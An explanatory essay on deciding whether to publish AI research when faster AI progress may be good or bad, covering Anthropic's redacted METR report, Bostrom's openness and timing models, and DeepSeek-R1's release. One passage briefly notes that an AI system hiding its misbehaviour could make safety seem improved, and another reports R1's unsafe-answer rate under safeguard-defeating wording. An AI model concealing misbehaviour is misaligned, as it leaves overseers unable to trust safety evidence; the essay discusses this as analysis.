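# Deciding whether to publish AI research when faster AI progress may be good or bad

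## What a publisher decides and why the direction of the effect is in doubt

AI research spreads mostly through publication. A company, university group or lone researcher describes a finding in a paper, sometimes with code or data, and other groups build on it. The field strongly favours this openness. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) note in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that AI researchers protested against a new closed-access journal and that many leading conferences were moving towards requiring code and datasets.

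Publication tends to speed up the field because other groups build on what they read. The acceleration from a publication is the amount by which it brings forward later advances in AI capability. Faster progress could bring cures, cheaper goods and scientific discoveries sooner, but it could also bring very capable systems into use before anyone knows how to control or govern them. A publisher who cannot tell which effect outweighs the other does not know the sign of the acceleration, which is positive if the acceleration is good on balance and negative if it is bad. The publisher still has to decide what to do with the paper, and a publication rule is a policy for making that decision given what the publisher believes.

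The AI developer Anthropic faced such a choice in November 2026. It had let four researchers from an outside nonprofit spend 11 weeks studying how much AI systems were speeding up its own research. The resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended them in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the material was commercially sensitive and might have shown others how to go faster, which would have made the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions made the report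 harder to check and called the decision a tradeoff.

Critics disliked the result, and one sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much". Anthropic had both commercial and safety reasons to redact, so an outsider cannot tell how much safety influenced the decision. In 2019, Whittlestone and Ovadya raised a similar worry that laboratories might use the danger of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

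### The options

Publishing or not publishing are only the two ends of the range. Whittlestone and Ovadya break a release down into its content, its timing and its distribution (who receives it). In practice a publisher can choose among five courses:

- publish in full, with the paper, the code, the data and any trained model;
- publish the results without the methods behind them;
- share the work privately with chosen groups;
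- delay, and publish some or all of it later;
- withhold it indefinitely.

A laboratory can release different parts of its research in different ways. It may publish the results today, send the methods to two partners and release the code next year. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposal for research standards, includes such combinations among its four levels of disclosure. One level is public release with the capability-relevant details removed. Another is time-locked release, in which researchers announce the work and the reasons for it now and publish the material later. The proposal's model is the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and side-effect data but keep the synthesis route private.

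Full publication is also rarer than the field's norms suggest. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few groups release a system that a reader can run, and that many leave out the models, data or source code needed for a straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons. A laboratory that holds something back because it might speed up AI progress is therefore doing what many groups already do, but for a new reason.

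Researchers disagree about what the normal publication practice should be. In March 2019 the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body, and the AI developer OpenAI hosted a dinner at which guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary company. Each group had to decide whether to publish an invented breakthrough with possible malicious uses, including its paper, code, training data and trained model. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, report a survey of 20 researchers conducted after the dinner. One sizeable group of respondents thought openness best in almost all cases, another favoured review before publication, and a third favoured sharing within trusted groups. The sample was tiny, and the hosts themselves called the survey unscientific. They did find consensus that if the field restricts publication, it should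 do so under common norms instead of leaving each organisation to write its own.

### Methods, measurements and weights

What a publication contains affects how it speeds the field up, and three kinds of content need separate treatment.

A paper speeds up progress most directly when it publishes a method, such as a way to train a model to the same level of ability with less computing power. Any group with suitable hardware can adopt the method, combine it with its own techniques, and keep using it for the models it trains afterwards.

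From a test score, or a curve of how performance grows with computing power, rivals can learn that something is possible, how far behind they are, and sometimes which line of research paid off. They don't learn how to achieve the result. Publishing such measurements may also attract investors. Regulators and safety researchers need the same figures, which makes it awkward to decide whether to release them. In the same month as the Anthropic redactions, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* released internal measurements while conceding that they gave competitors a clearer picture. Some measurements can also reveal methods. McCandlish did not want to share "exactly what is driving the speedup", and a measurement that specific would show a competitor which methods to try.

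Weights are the numbers that training produces and a model needs to run. Anyone who has them can run the model, train it further for a new purpose or use its output to train other models, without paying for the original training. But weights do not directly show how to build a larger successor. Publishing them therefore probably first increases the number of people who can work with a capable model, and only later speeds up the most advanced research, through what those people discover or the pressure they put on the field's leaders.

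A publisher can release all three together or separate them. In 2019, OpenAI published a paper on its language model GPT-2 but at first withheld the full model's weights.

### Counterfactual acceleration

A method that saves a year of work may speed up the field by less than a year, because someone else might have published it soon anyway. Suppose a laboratory publishes a training method in January, and a second group would otherwise have found and published it in July. The January paper gives the field the method only six months early. Later advances may arrive less than six months early if a shortage of chips holds everyone up. But if the second group would have kept the method secret, everyone else would have waited for a third discoverer, and the January paper brings the method forward by more than six months. The publisher has to guess who would find the method next, when they would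 find it, and whether they would publish it.

Leibowicz and colleagues put the likely delay from one party's refusal to publish at "a few months or years". In many cases, the decision whether to publish could go either way depending on where in that range the delay falls.

The effect of publishing also depends on who reads the paper. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) find that, among people who want to misuse a technology, publication most helps those with enough skill to apply the knowledge but too little to discover it. The same reasoning seems to hold for AI developers. A published method does little for a rival that was about to find it or a group without the hardware to use it. The largest gains go to capable groups somewhat behind the leader.

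Shevlane and Dafoe nonetheless object to one use of counterfactual reasoning. Researchers sometimes say that their paper can do no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this argument out and have researchers ask what they would want the whole field to decide. For example, five laboratories might hold the same dangerous method, each reasoning that one of the other four is bound to release it. Each is right that its own paper adds almost nothing, but all five then publish, and the method is out as early as possible, though perhaps none of them wanted that.

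Asking which publication norm everyone should follow is useful for a field that can coordinate, or for a laboratory whose example others will follow. It is less useful for a laboratory whose competitors will publish the same result regardless, because that laboratory gives something up by holding back without delaying the result. An estimate of what one release will cause has to account for whoever would make the discovery next. Choosing a norm for everyone is a different problem, because the norm would also bind that next discoverer.

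### Why speed differs from misuse

Most of the early debate on AI publication concerned misuse, in which someone who intends harm gets hold of the means, for example by using a language model to write fake news. Faster progress can do damage even when everyone involved means well, because capabilities arrive before the safeguards they require. Shevlane and Dafoe restrict their framework to direct, intentional use and set aside structural risks such as military instability and unemployment, so their conclusions about disclosure do not settle the question of harm from faster progress.

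*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes how faster progress could do harm if AI systems take over AI research. People and institutions may not respond faster just because the technology advances faster. Safety research may also speed up less than capability research because safety is harder to measure. For example, a system that hides its misbehaviour can make safety appear to have improved. But faster progress would also bring AI's benefits sooner, and could speed up safety and security research. The paper concludes that the overall balance "remains unclear".

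The two kinds of harm also call for different remedies. Sharing a technique privately with a few trusted laboratories keeps it away from criminals, but those laboratories may be the ones best able to use it to speed up progress. Delaying publication helps against misuse if defenders use the time to prepare. It helps against harm from faster progress to the extent that it postpones later advances, and it helps more if safety work continues in the meantime.

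### Three states of mind

Researchers are almost evenly divided on whether they would like the field to move faster. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research group that surveys authors at the main AI conferences and journals, asked them which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. The analysis covered 1,580 respondents. The answers are nearly two years old, the survey's response rate was 10 per cent, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented.

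Many researchers may be quite sure of their view even if researchers as a group are evenly split, so a single publisher's belief has to be described separately, usually as a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Let p be the publisher's credence that faster progress is good and, for simplicity, let 1 − p be the credence that it is bad.

Some publishers think that acceleration is bad and have a p well below one half, say 0.2. McCandlish's statement fits this description, at least for the acceleration of Anthropic's competitors.

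Others think faster AI progress is equally likely to be good or bad, so their p is 0.5. They hold a definite opinion, though it sounds modest, that the considerations on the two sides balance, as they do for a fair coin.

Still others have looked at the arguments and can't justify 0.5 or any other single probability, a position that some philosophers represent with a range of credences. They can sound like people at 0.5, since both will say that they don't know whether faster progress is good. But unlike a publisher at 0.5, they have no probability to put into a calculation when they have to act.

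### The worked decision

The publisher calculates expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely the publisher thinks it is. Suppose a laboratory has found a new training method and must decide whether to publish it. The acceleration is worth 100 units if faster progress is good and -100 if it is bad. Either way, publication adds 2 units because other researchers check the method for errors and use it. Withholding is the baseline, worth 0, so the figures of 100 and -100 count only the effect beyond what the next discoverer would have caused anyway.

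| | Faster progress is good (credence p) | Faster progress is bad (credence 1 − p) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +102 | −98 | 200p − 98 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the expected value of publishing, found by multiplying each outcome by its credence and adding the results: 102p − 98(1 − p) = 200p − 98. Publishing breaks even at p = 0.49. A laboratory with p = 0.2 gets −58, so it should withhold if it goes by expected value. At p = 0.5 the two large effects cancel, leaving the 2 units for scrutiny and use, so publishing comes out ahead. At p = 0.48 the result is −2, so lowering p by two hundredths reverses the decision. It is doubtful that anyone can know their own credence on such a question to two decimal places.

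These numbers are all invented to show the structure of the problem and don't describe any real paper. The break-even point depends on the assumption that the good and bad outcomes are the same size. If the harm from acceleration were 200 instead of 100, publishing would be worthwhile only if p were above 0.66. The break-even point also depends on how soon someone else would make the same discovery. If a rival were so close behind that publication caused only a tenth of the acceleration, the two outcomes would be +12 and −8, and publishing would break even at p = 0.4. This overstates the case for publishing, because the rival's paper would also bring some of the scrutiny. The table also leaves out delay, whose value depends on what the laboratory could learn while it waits.

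Seven publication rules bear on a case like this one:

- Publish by default: release the method unless there is a specific reason to hold it back.
- Withhold by default: keep the method private unless there is a specific reason to release it.
- Delay to keep the choice open: hold the method back for now, since the laboratory can publish later but cannot recall what it has published.
- Compare safety gain with capability gain: release the method if it does more for research on making AI safe than for research on making AI more capable.
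- Act on a best estimate: settle on the most reasonable value of p, put it into the formula and publish if the result is above zero.
- Take a vote: ask several informed people and do what the majority favours.
- Admit that no estimate is justified: accept that the evidence supports no particular value of p, and stop relying on the formula.

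## Bostrom's two analyses: openness (2017) and the timing of superintelligence (2026)

The formula in the worked decision requires a value for p, the credence that faster progress is good. Two papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom bear on it. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) examines whether AI developers should share their work. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) examines how soon people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at almost every mental task. People who agree on most of the facts in these papers can still have very different values of p.

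### Openness, speed and the leader's margin

The 2017 paper distinguishes openness required of every developer from openness chosen by one. A law or strong norm that forced everyone to share might slow AI progress, because companies that cannot keep an idea to themselves have less reason to pay for research. A single laboratory that shares more than it has to is more likely to speed up the field, because its choice has little effect on its rivals' incentives. This isn't certain, since Bostrom cites an economic model in which donated research displaces a larger amount of commercial research. His best guess is still that unilateral openness speeds progress, especially for theory and for process improvements, a category that includes the training method in the worked decision.

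Bostrom expects openness to change the speed of AI progress only modestly, and he thinks its effect on the race between developers matters more in the long run. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the leader from the rest, and more developers are close behind.

A lead gives a developer time for safety work. If making a finished system safe takes six more months, a developer nine months ahead can do that work and still launch first, but one three months ahead would have to give up the lead, perhaps to someone less careful. The same is true if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, since only a developer with a large lead can accept that slowdown and stay in front. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

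These effects depend on what a developer shares. Sharing science and source code does the most to speed up progress and shrink the leader's lead. Bostrom makes an exception for early work, because if advanced AI is far off, whatever a laboratory publishes now would have spread anyway before the final stage. A laboratory could then publish freely at first and stop later. But if it can stop whenever it likes, its openness is not a credible promise to share the benefits of AI, and a credible promise would give rivals less reason to race. The exception also looks weaker than it did in 2017. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom puts the lead of whichever developer is ahead at a few months, which may be less than the safety work in his example would take.

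Openness about capabilities (what systems can do and what developers expect next) has mixed effects. It gives governments and the public time to prepare, but it may also intensify the race. Openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good" to Bostrom as long as it doesn't reveal much else, since it helps every competitor control its systems. He also generally welcomes openness about goals and governance, because competitors who expect to gain from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners to beat it.

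### Present people and future generations

Bostrom's assessment of faster AI progress depends on whose interests count. Faster progress looks good on a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by how things go for people who already exist. Almost 1 per cent of them die each year, and superintelligence might cut that rate dramatically, so even a small change in its arrival date could determine whether millions of people live to benefit.

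A time-neutral view gives well-being the same weight whenever it occurs, including in generations not yet born. Delay itself then loses very little. If humanity has a billion good years ahead, starting them a year late loses about a billionth of the total. If that delay lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million, it would lose one year's worth of value but save a thousand years' worth in expectation. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be best if they reduced existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential.

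On the time-neutral view, then, whether faster AI progress is good or bad depends almost entirely on whether it makes such a catastrophe more likely. In 2017 Bostrom called the overall effect of speed uncertain on this view. Faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control AI, but a well-controlled superintelligence could protect humanity sooner from engineered pathogens or nuclear war. He was more confident that the tighter race would be bad on balance for existential risk.

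In the worked decision, a laboratory that counts only existing people might arrive at p = 0.7, which gives publication an expected value of +42. If it also counted future generations, it might arrive at p = 0.3 from the same factual beliefs, and the expected value would be −38. It would then also have to drop the assumption that the good and bad outcomes are equally large, because extinction is a far greater loss when future generations count.

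The table leaves out the race, in which publication may shrink a careful leader's margin. If that loss is 10 units whether faster progress is good or bad, the expected value of publishing becomes 200p − 108. The break-even point rises from 0.49 to 0.54, so a laboratory at p = 0.5 should withhold its research.

### The 2026 timing model

The 2026 paper considers only the interests of existing people. Its simplest model assumes that they have 40 years left on average. A successful launch of superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 more years on average. A failed launch would kill everyone at once. If r is the risk of failure, launching now gives people more expected years of life than never launching if (1 − r) × 1,400 > 40, or r is below about 97 per cent.

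That figure compares launching now with never launching, but launching later is also possible. The more useful version of the model includes safety research that reduces the risk while people wait, and weighs that gain against the deaths that occur in the meantime. Suppose the risk at launch is 20 per cent and a year of safety work removes a tenth of it. Waiting a year then raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points. But if people have 40 years of life left on average, 2.5 per cent of them die each year in the model, and each loses an 80 per cent chance of a very long life. That loss also comes to 2 points, so waiting and launching are about equally good. If the risk is 50 per cent, a year's wait gains 5 points and loses 1.25, so waiting is better.

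In general, waiting is better than launching until the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k). Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and k is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, k is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19 per cent.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best delays, among many others:

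| Assumptions | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk falls 1% a year | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| Risk falls 10% a year | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Risk falls 50% a year | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| Risk falls 1% a year, future discounted at 3% | launch now | launch now | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
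| Risk falls 10% a year, future discounted at 3% | launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |

A short wait can be best when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or when it is very fast, because the safety work is soon finished. Discounting, which gives later years of life less weight, lengthens most of these delays because the extra centuries of life that a successful launch could bring are far off, while the risk of dying in a failed launch is near.

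Bostrom then adds a stage that matters more for publication, the period after researchers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human-level ability in all areas. He expects safety work to go fastest once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the actual system. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months, then at 25 per cent for a year, and more slowly after that.

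If the initial risk is 20 per cent and people can choose the pace, the best plan in this scenario is to skip the five-year wait for AGI and then pause for 1.3 years before launch. Superintelligence then arrives 3.7 years before AGI would have arrived by default. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the initial risk is 80 per cent, the best plan is not to accelerate, and to pause for 2.2 years after AGI arrives.

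A laboratory that accepts the 20 per cent scenario has a reason to publish its training method, because reaching AGI sooner is better in that scenario. But most of the benefit depends on pausing before launch. In the scenario, 1.3 years of work during the pause cut the risk from 20 per cent to a little over 10, so a laboratory that rushed to AGI and could not pause would launch at the full 20. Bostrom (2017) argues that sharing science and code makes such a pause harder because it brings competitors closer. Publishing the method could therefore bring AGI sooner but reduce the lead the laboratory needs in order to pause.

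### Objections to the model

Much of the criticism of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concerns its restriction to existing people. In the online discussion of the paper, one critic argued that this moral assumption determines the answer before any modelling, because if only present people count and only AI can save them from death, they should of course gamble heavily on AI. The critic added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on slim hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

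Bostrom replied that he was working out the person-affecting view as one element of a more complicated ethics, not as his whole position. He also thinks that governments, in practice, come closer to benefiting their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. That may well be true of budgets, but it doesn't follow that voters would accept extinction in exchange for longer lives, and the critic was right to treat these as separate claims.

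Jan Kulveit, another participant, objected that the model misdescribes the preferences even of existing people, who want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. A count of life-years leaves this out. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting but concern for ageing parents favours haste, so the two may roughly cancel out. This answer addresses family ties better than the wish for humanity to continue, which he left for a separate analysis.

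Another worry in the discussion was that people would quote the paper loosely as a case for acceleration. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, came close to doing so in *Import AI 445*. He headed his summary of the paper "so we should go for it", though he allowed in the next line that slowing down might make sense at the very end. Bostrom writes in the paper that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

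Other objections concern the inputs. The simple model treats failure as instant death, so its worst outcome is zero further years. Several critics pointed out that badly governed AI could be worse than that, for example if a few people used it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure meant living 1,400 years, each as bad as a year after success would be good, the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never comparison would drop from 97 per cent to about 49 per cent.

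The model may also exaggerate how many people die during a short delay. Its rate of 2.5 per cent a year comes from spreading a 40-year life expectancy evenly over time, while Bostrom's 2017 figure for actual deaths was just under 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, waiting a year when the risk is 20 per cent loses 0.8 points and still gains 2. Putting that rate into the threshold formula, with risk falling by 10 per cent a year, lengthens the best delay from eight months to about eight and a half years. The true best delay would be somewhat shorter, since the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. Still, the case for haste at moderate levels of risk seems to depend heavily on the simplified death rate.

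Bostrom also models a sharp fall in death rates before launch, brought about by medicine that does not need superintelligence. In a scenario where AGI is already available and the initial risk is 50 per cent, this fall lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. One critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a fall is, although he builds detailed scenarios for safety research. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but noted that it has been slow so far. He suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason to save any pause for late in the process.

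### Whether progress brings the end forward

The time-neutral view raises a problem for the case for speed that has little to do with AI in particular. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord represents humanity's future as a curve showing how well things are going at each moment. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Advancing all progress by a year moves the curve a year to the left. In *On the value of advancing progress*, Ord (2024) shows that the value of this shift depends on what happens at the end of the curve.

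Suppose that life is worth 10 units this year, that it improves by one unit a year, and that humanity lasts exactly a century. If progress jumps ahead by a year and humanity still ends on the same date, each of the 100 years is one unit better, for a total gain of 100 units. This might be the case if an asteroid ends humanity, since the date of impact doesn't depend on progress. But if humanity's own technology destroys it, the end may also come a year sooner. Humanity then skips this year and lives through the rest of the same future, so it loses the 10 units this year was worth.

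Ord thinks we know too little to say which case is closer to the truth, and that this undermines the usual argument for advancing progress. He recommends either studying how progress and extinction are connected or trying to advance some kinds of progress relative to others. Discounting the future would make the loss at the far end count for less, but he finds that defence troubling. *Responses to Toby Ord’s ‘critique’ of progress studies?* quotes him comparing it to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

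One possible reply comes from economic work by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Bostrom summarises in 2026. Aschenbrenner argues that humanity is passing through a dangerous period in which it can build catastrophic technologies but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth might shorten that period and improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it increases the danger in the near term. This argument would apply to AI only if the extra wealth turned into effective safeguards before the extra capability caused harm.

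That seems doubtful if safety research lags. Bostrom pointed out in 2017 that safety researchers already share much of their work, so greater openness across the field would mostly help capability research. But he also argued that openness might help safety more, because safety is harder to measure than capability, so developers can fool themselves about it more easily and have more to gain from outside critics. Outsiders may also care more about the public good than a developer's own staff do. However, these benefits require outsiders to be able to examine advanced systems, and publishing a training method gives them little access.

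### Why speed might be safer

Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways in which an AI pause could go wrong. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret and military programmes. Governments might build an oppressive system to enforce the ban. People who called for a pause too early might lose the credibility to call for one later. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the pause and create an overhang, so that AI advances suddenly when work resumes and people have little experience with weaker systems. The world would also stay exposed for longer to dangers that advanced AI could reduce.

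Most of these arguments are against a pause that governments impose or activists demand. A laboratory that keeps one training method private needs no enforcement system and drives nobody underground. The points about overhang and other dangers still apply, on a much smaller scale, because withholding a method also delays later advances. They give the laboratory some reason to raise p, but much less than if the whole list applied.

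Who is ahead also matters. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the front-runner uses some of its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. If the leader is the most careful developer, anything that helps others catch up shortens the time available for those precautions. If the leader is reckless, a closer race may do less harm, and it makes one small group less able to keep the benefits of AI for itself. Whether a laboratory should publish therefore depends partly on its view of its competitors, but laboratories are not neutral judges of which developer is most careful.

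### What evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers could learn more about how quickly safety work reduces risk, and whether it speeds up once they have the finished system. They could measure how far ahead the leading developer is and how much one publication narrows the gap. Trials of longevity treatments will show whether medicine can lower death rates without superintelligence. Whether progress brings humanity's end closer is also a factual question, but people can study it only indirectly because extinction happens at most once.

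People who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about how much weight future generations deserve, whether a year of life counts for less because it is far off, and whether the old and the sick, who have the most to gain from an early launch, should get priority. When the risk is 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, adding a 3 per cent discount rate changes the best choice in Bostrom's model from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

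A laboratory that is unsure about the facts has a reason to delay publication if the evidence is likely to arrive soon, but it can expect waiting to help much less if it is unsure about values.

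## DeepSeek-R1: publishing by default

A laboratory that doesn't expect to settle on a value for p may want a rule that doesn't require one. The field usually follows such a rule, which is to publish unless someone shows that publishing would do harm. A prominent example is the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek's release of its language model R1 in January 2025.

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI launched the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, but did not publish the key details of its training. R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, and DeepSeek published much of its method.

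### What DeepSeek released and what it kept

DeepSeek published the weights of R1, of an experimental version called R1-Zero and of six smaller models, along with code for running them. The licence lets anyone use and modify R1. The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains the training method. Its first version, quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), already described the main stages of training and two approaches that had failed. Knowing what failed is useful to competitors because they can skip those experiments.

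DeepSeek did not release its training data or training code. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), who rate the openness of AI models, therefore called the DeepSeek family "open weights" at best, not open source.

In September 2025, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to add technical details, a description of the kinds of training data and an account of the model's safety. The new material also included the cost of training R1, which was $294,000 on top of about $6 million for the base model. DeepSeek released samples of its data but not the full set.

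### The recipe

The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. It starts from a base model that has learned to predict text. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model writes 16 answers. A simple program checks them, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution, and gives points for a correct answer and for the required layout. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then scores each answer against the others:

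advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, that a right answer earns 1 point, and that all 16 have the required layout. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers slightly more likely and the wrong ones slightly less likely, then moves on to new questions. After 10,400 such rounds, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

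Other groups could easily copy R1-Zero's training method because it used no human-written examples of reasoning and no second AI model to judge answers. GRPO, the training algorithm, also doesn't need the extra model that a common older algorithm uses to predict rewards. That extra model is usually about as large as the one being trained.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To produce R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples and finished with more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same competition, against 79.2 for o1.

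The weights also gave other groups a shortcut called distillation, which means training a smaller model on R1's answers. In DeepSeek's tests, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0 per cent on the AIME after reinforcement learning alone, while one of the same size scored 72.6 per cent after distillation from R1. R1's weights may therefore have been more useful than the recipe to groups with limited computing power.

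### How quickly others reproduced it

By 28 January 2025, engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, were trying to recreate R1, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face wants to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model* (2025). Their project, *Open R1*, aimed to build the parts that DeepSeek had not released so that anyone could reproduce the whole process. University groups in Berkeley and Hong Kong tried the method on small models. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) reports that by April one replication had reached 43.3 per cent on the AIME with a model of 7 billion parameters.

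A more informative result came on 17 March from *DAPO* (2025), whose listed contacts are at Tsinghua University and the technology company ByteDance. It reports 50 points on the AIME from a 32-billion-parameter base model, beating DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learning result at that size with half as many training steps. The DAPO team also published its training code and data. It complained that researchers were still struggling to reproduce R1's results because DeepSeek had concealed important details. The omissions therefore seem to have slowed others down, but not for long. In May, the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described replications that had reached comparable performance with similar procedures and open data.

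These projects show capable groups catching up, but not that OpenAI or any other leading developer moved faster. The leaders may still have felt more pressure to hurry once their rivals were closer.

### How much of this was due to publication

o1 had already shown that long chains of reasoning worked, which gave every laboratory a reason to look for the method. DeepSeek matched it about four months later, and others were not far off. A model called QwQ-32B-Preview, which anyone could download, had come out in 2024 and scored 50.0 per cent on the AIME. DeepSeek had itself published GRPO in 2024. In the same month as R1, another group, the Kimi Team, put out a paper called *Kimi k1.5: Scaling Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, which appears in the references of *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026). If DeepSeek had said nothing, other researchers would probably have had a similar recipe within months.

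Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all the year's work on reinforcement learning in language models "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another". This doesn't show what the same researchers would have done without R1. Some of them might have followed the Kimi Team instead.

Releasing R1's weights probably made more difference than releasing the recipe, at least for groups that wanted to distil a strong model. QwQ-32B-Preview was well behind R1, and no other free model in DeepSeek's comparisons came close to o1.

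### The rule and its burden of proof

Publishing by default means publishing a paper unless whoever wants to withhold it produces evidence of a specific harm that outweighs the benefits. The paper is still published if the evidence is evenly balanced, or if there is only a worry that no one has answered and no evidence to support it.

DeepSeek said it wanted to promote the open-source community and give more people access to powerful AI. It did not present its release as an application of this rule. Its ethics statement discusses users who trick the model into giving dangerous answers or remove its safeguards with further training, but does not mention harm from faster progress.

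That omission points to a difficulty with the rule, because researchers can test for misuse far more easily than for harm from faster AI progress. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2 per cent of DeepSeek's dangerous questions, and to 85.9 per cent when DeepSeek added wording designed to defeat the safeguards. A separate filter on DeepSeek's own service cuts the second figure to 4.3 per cent, but anyone who downloads the weights can run R1 without the filter. Nobody can run a comparable test for acceleration, since that would require a second world in which DeepSeek had published nothing. When it is unclear whether acceleration is good or bad, hardly anyone can show that it does harm, so a rule of publishing unless harm is shown leads to publication in almost every case.

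DeepSeek published its detailed safety results months after releasing the weights, when nobody could recall the weights. The rule is useful only if someone looks for harm before the release.

### The case for the default, and the replies

R1 best illustrates the argument that publishing allows scrutiny. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the Nature paper, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", so that others can verify and improve its algorithms. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, another reviewer, thinks it is very hard to judge whether such systems are risky if companies don't share how they make them. But verifying a training method and improving it are often the same work. The DAPO team tried to reproduce DeepSeek's results, found that details were missing, worked out its own solutions and achieved faster training.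 A laboratory that wanted only verification could show its method to a few reviewers in confidence, though it would have fewer critics and could ignore them more easily.

Publication also gives more people access. By September 2025, users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times. *Reliable 'reasoning' AI agents may be just around the corner* (Meyer, 2025) reports that a Hugging Face researcher expected DeepSeek's innovations to lead to capable AI agents small enough for a phone. But most users need a model, and few need to know how to train one. A laboratory can offer the model as a service, or even release the weights, and keep the training method private. This leaves out researchers who want to train their own models, and much of the acceleration would come from their work.

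Openness can also limit concentrated power. If only one company knows how to build reasoning models, it decides who may use them and at what price, and R1 weakened OpenAI's position within months. But a closer race, as Bostrom argues, leaves a careful leader less time for safety work. Publishing the recipe also doesn't let everyone compete equally, since DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 specialised chips and already had a strong base model.

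The last argument for publishing is that people who withhold research may misjudge the danger, and outsiders can't easily tell how far commercial motives influenced them, as with Anthropic's redactions. Defenders of openness add that open-source software has been a great success for decades, but that success consisted largely of faster progress, so it can't settle whether faster progress is good in this case. People who publish may also misjudge the danger, and they can't take the paper back. This doesn't address the worry about commercial motives, but that worry seems to me a better argument for having outsiders review decisions to withhold than for publishing everything.

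### The default in the worked decision

To apply the rule to the invented training method, the laboratory has to decide how much evidence counts as showing harm. If it requires a credence of at least 0.8 that faster progress is bad, it publishes whenever p is above 0.2.

The laboratory should publish only when p is above 0.49 if it goes by expected value. The rule and the formula give different answers when p is between those two figures. At p = 0.3, for example, a laboratory following the rule would publish at an expected loss of 38 units.

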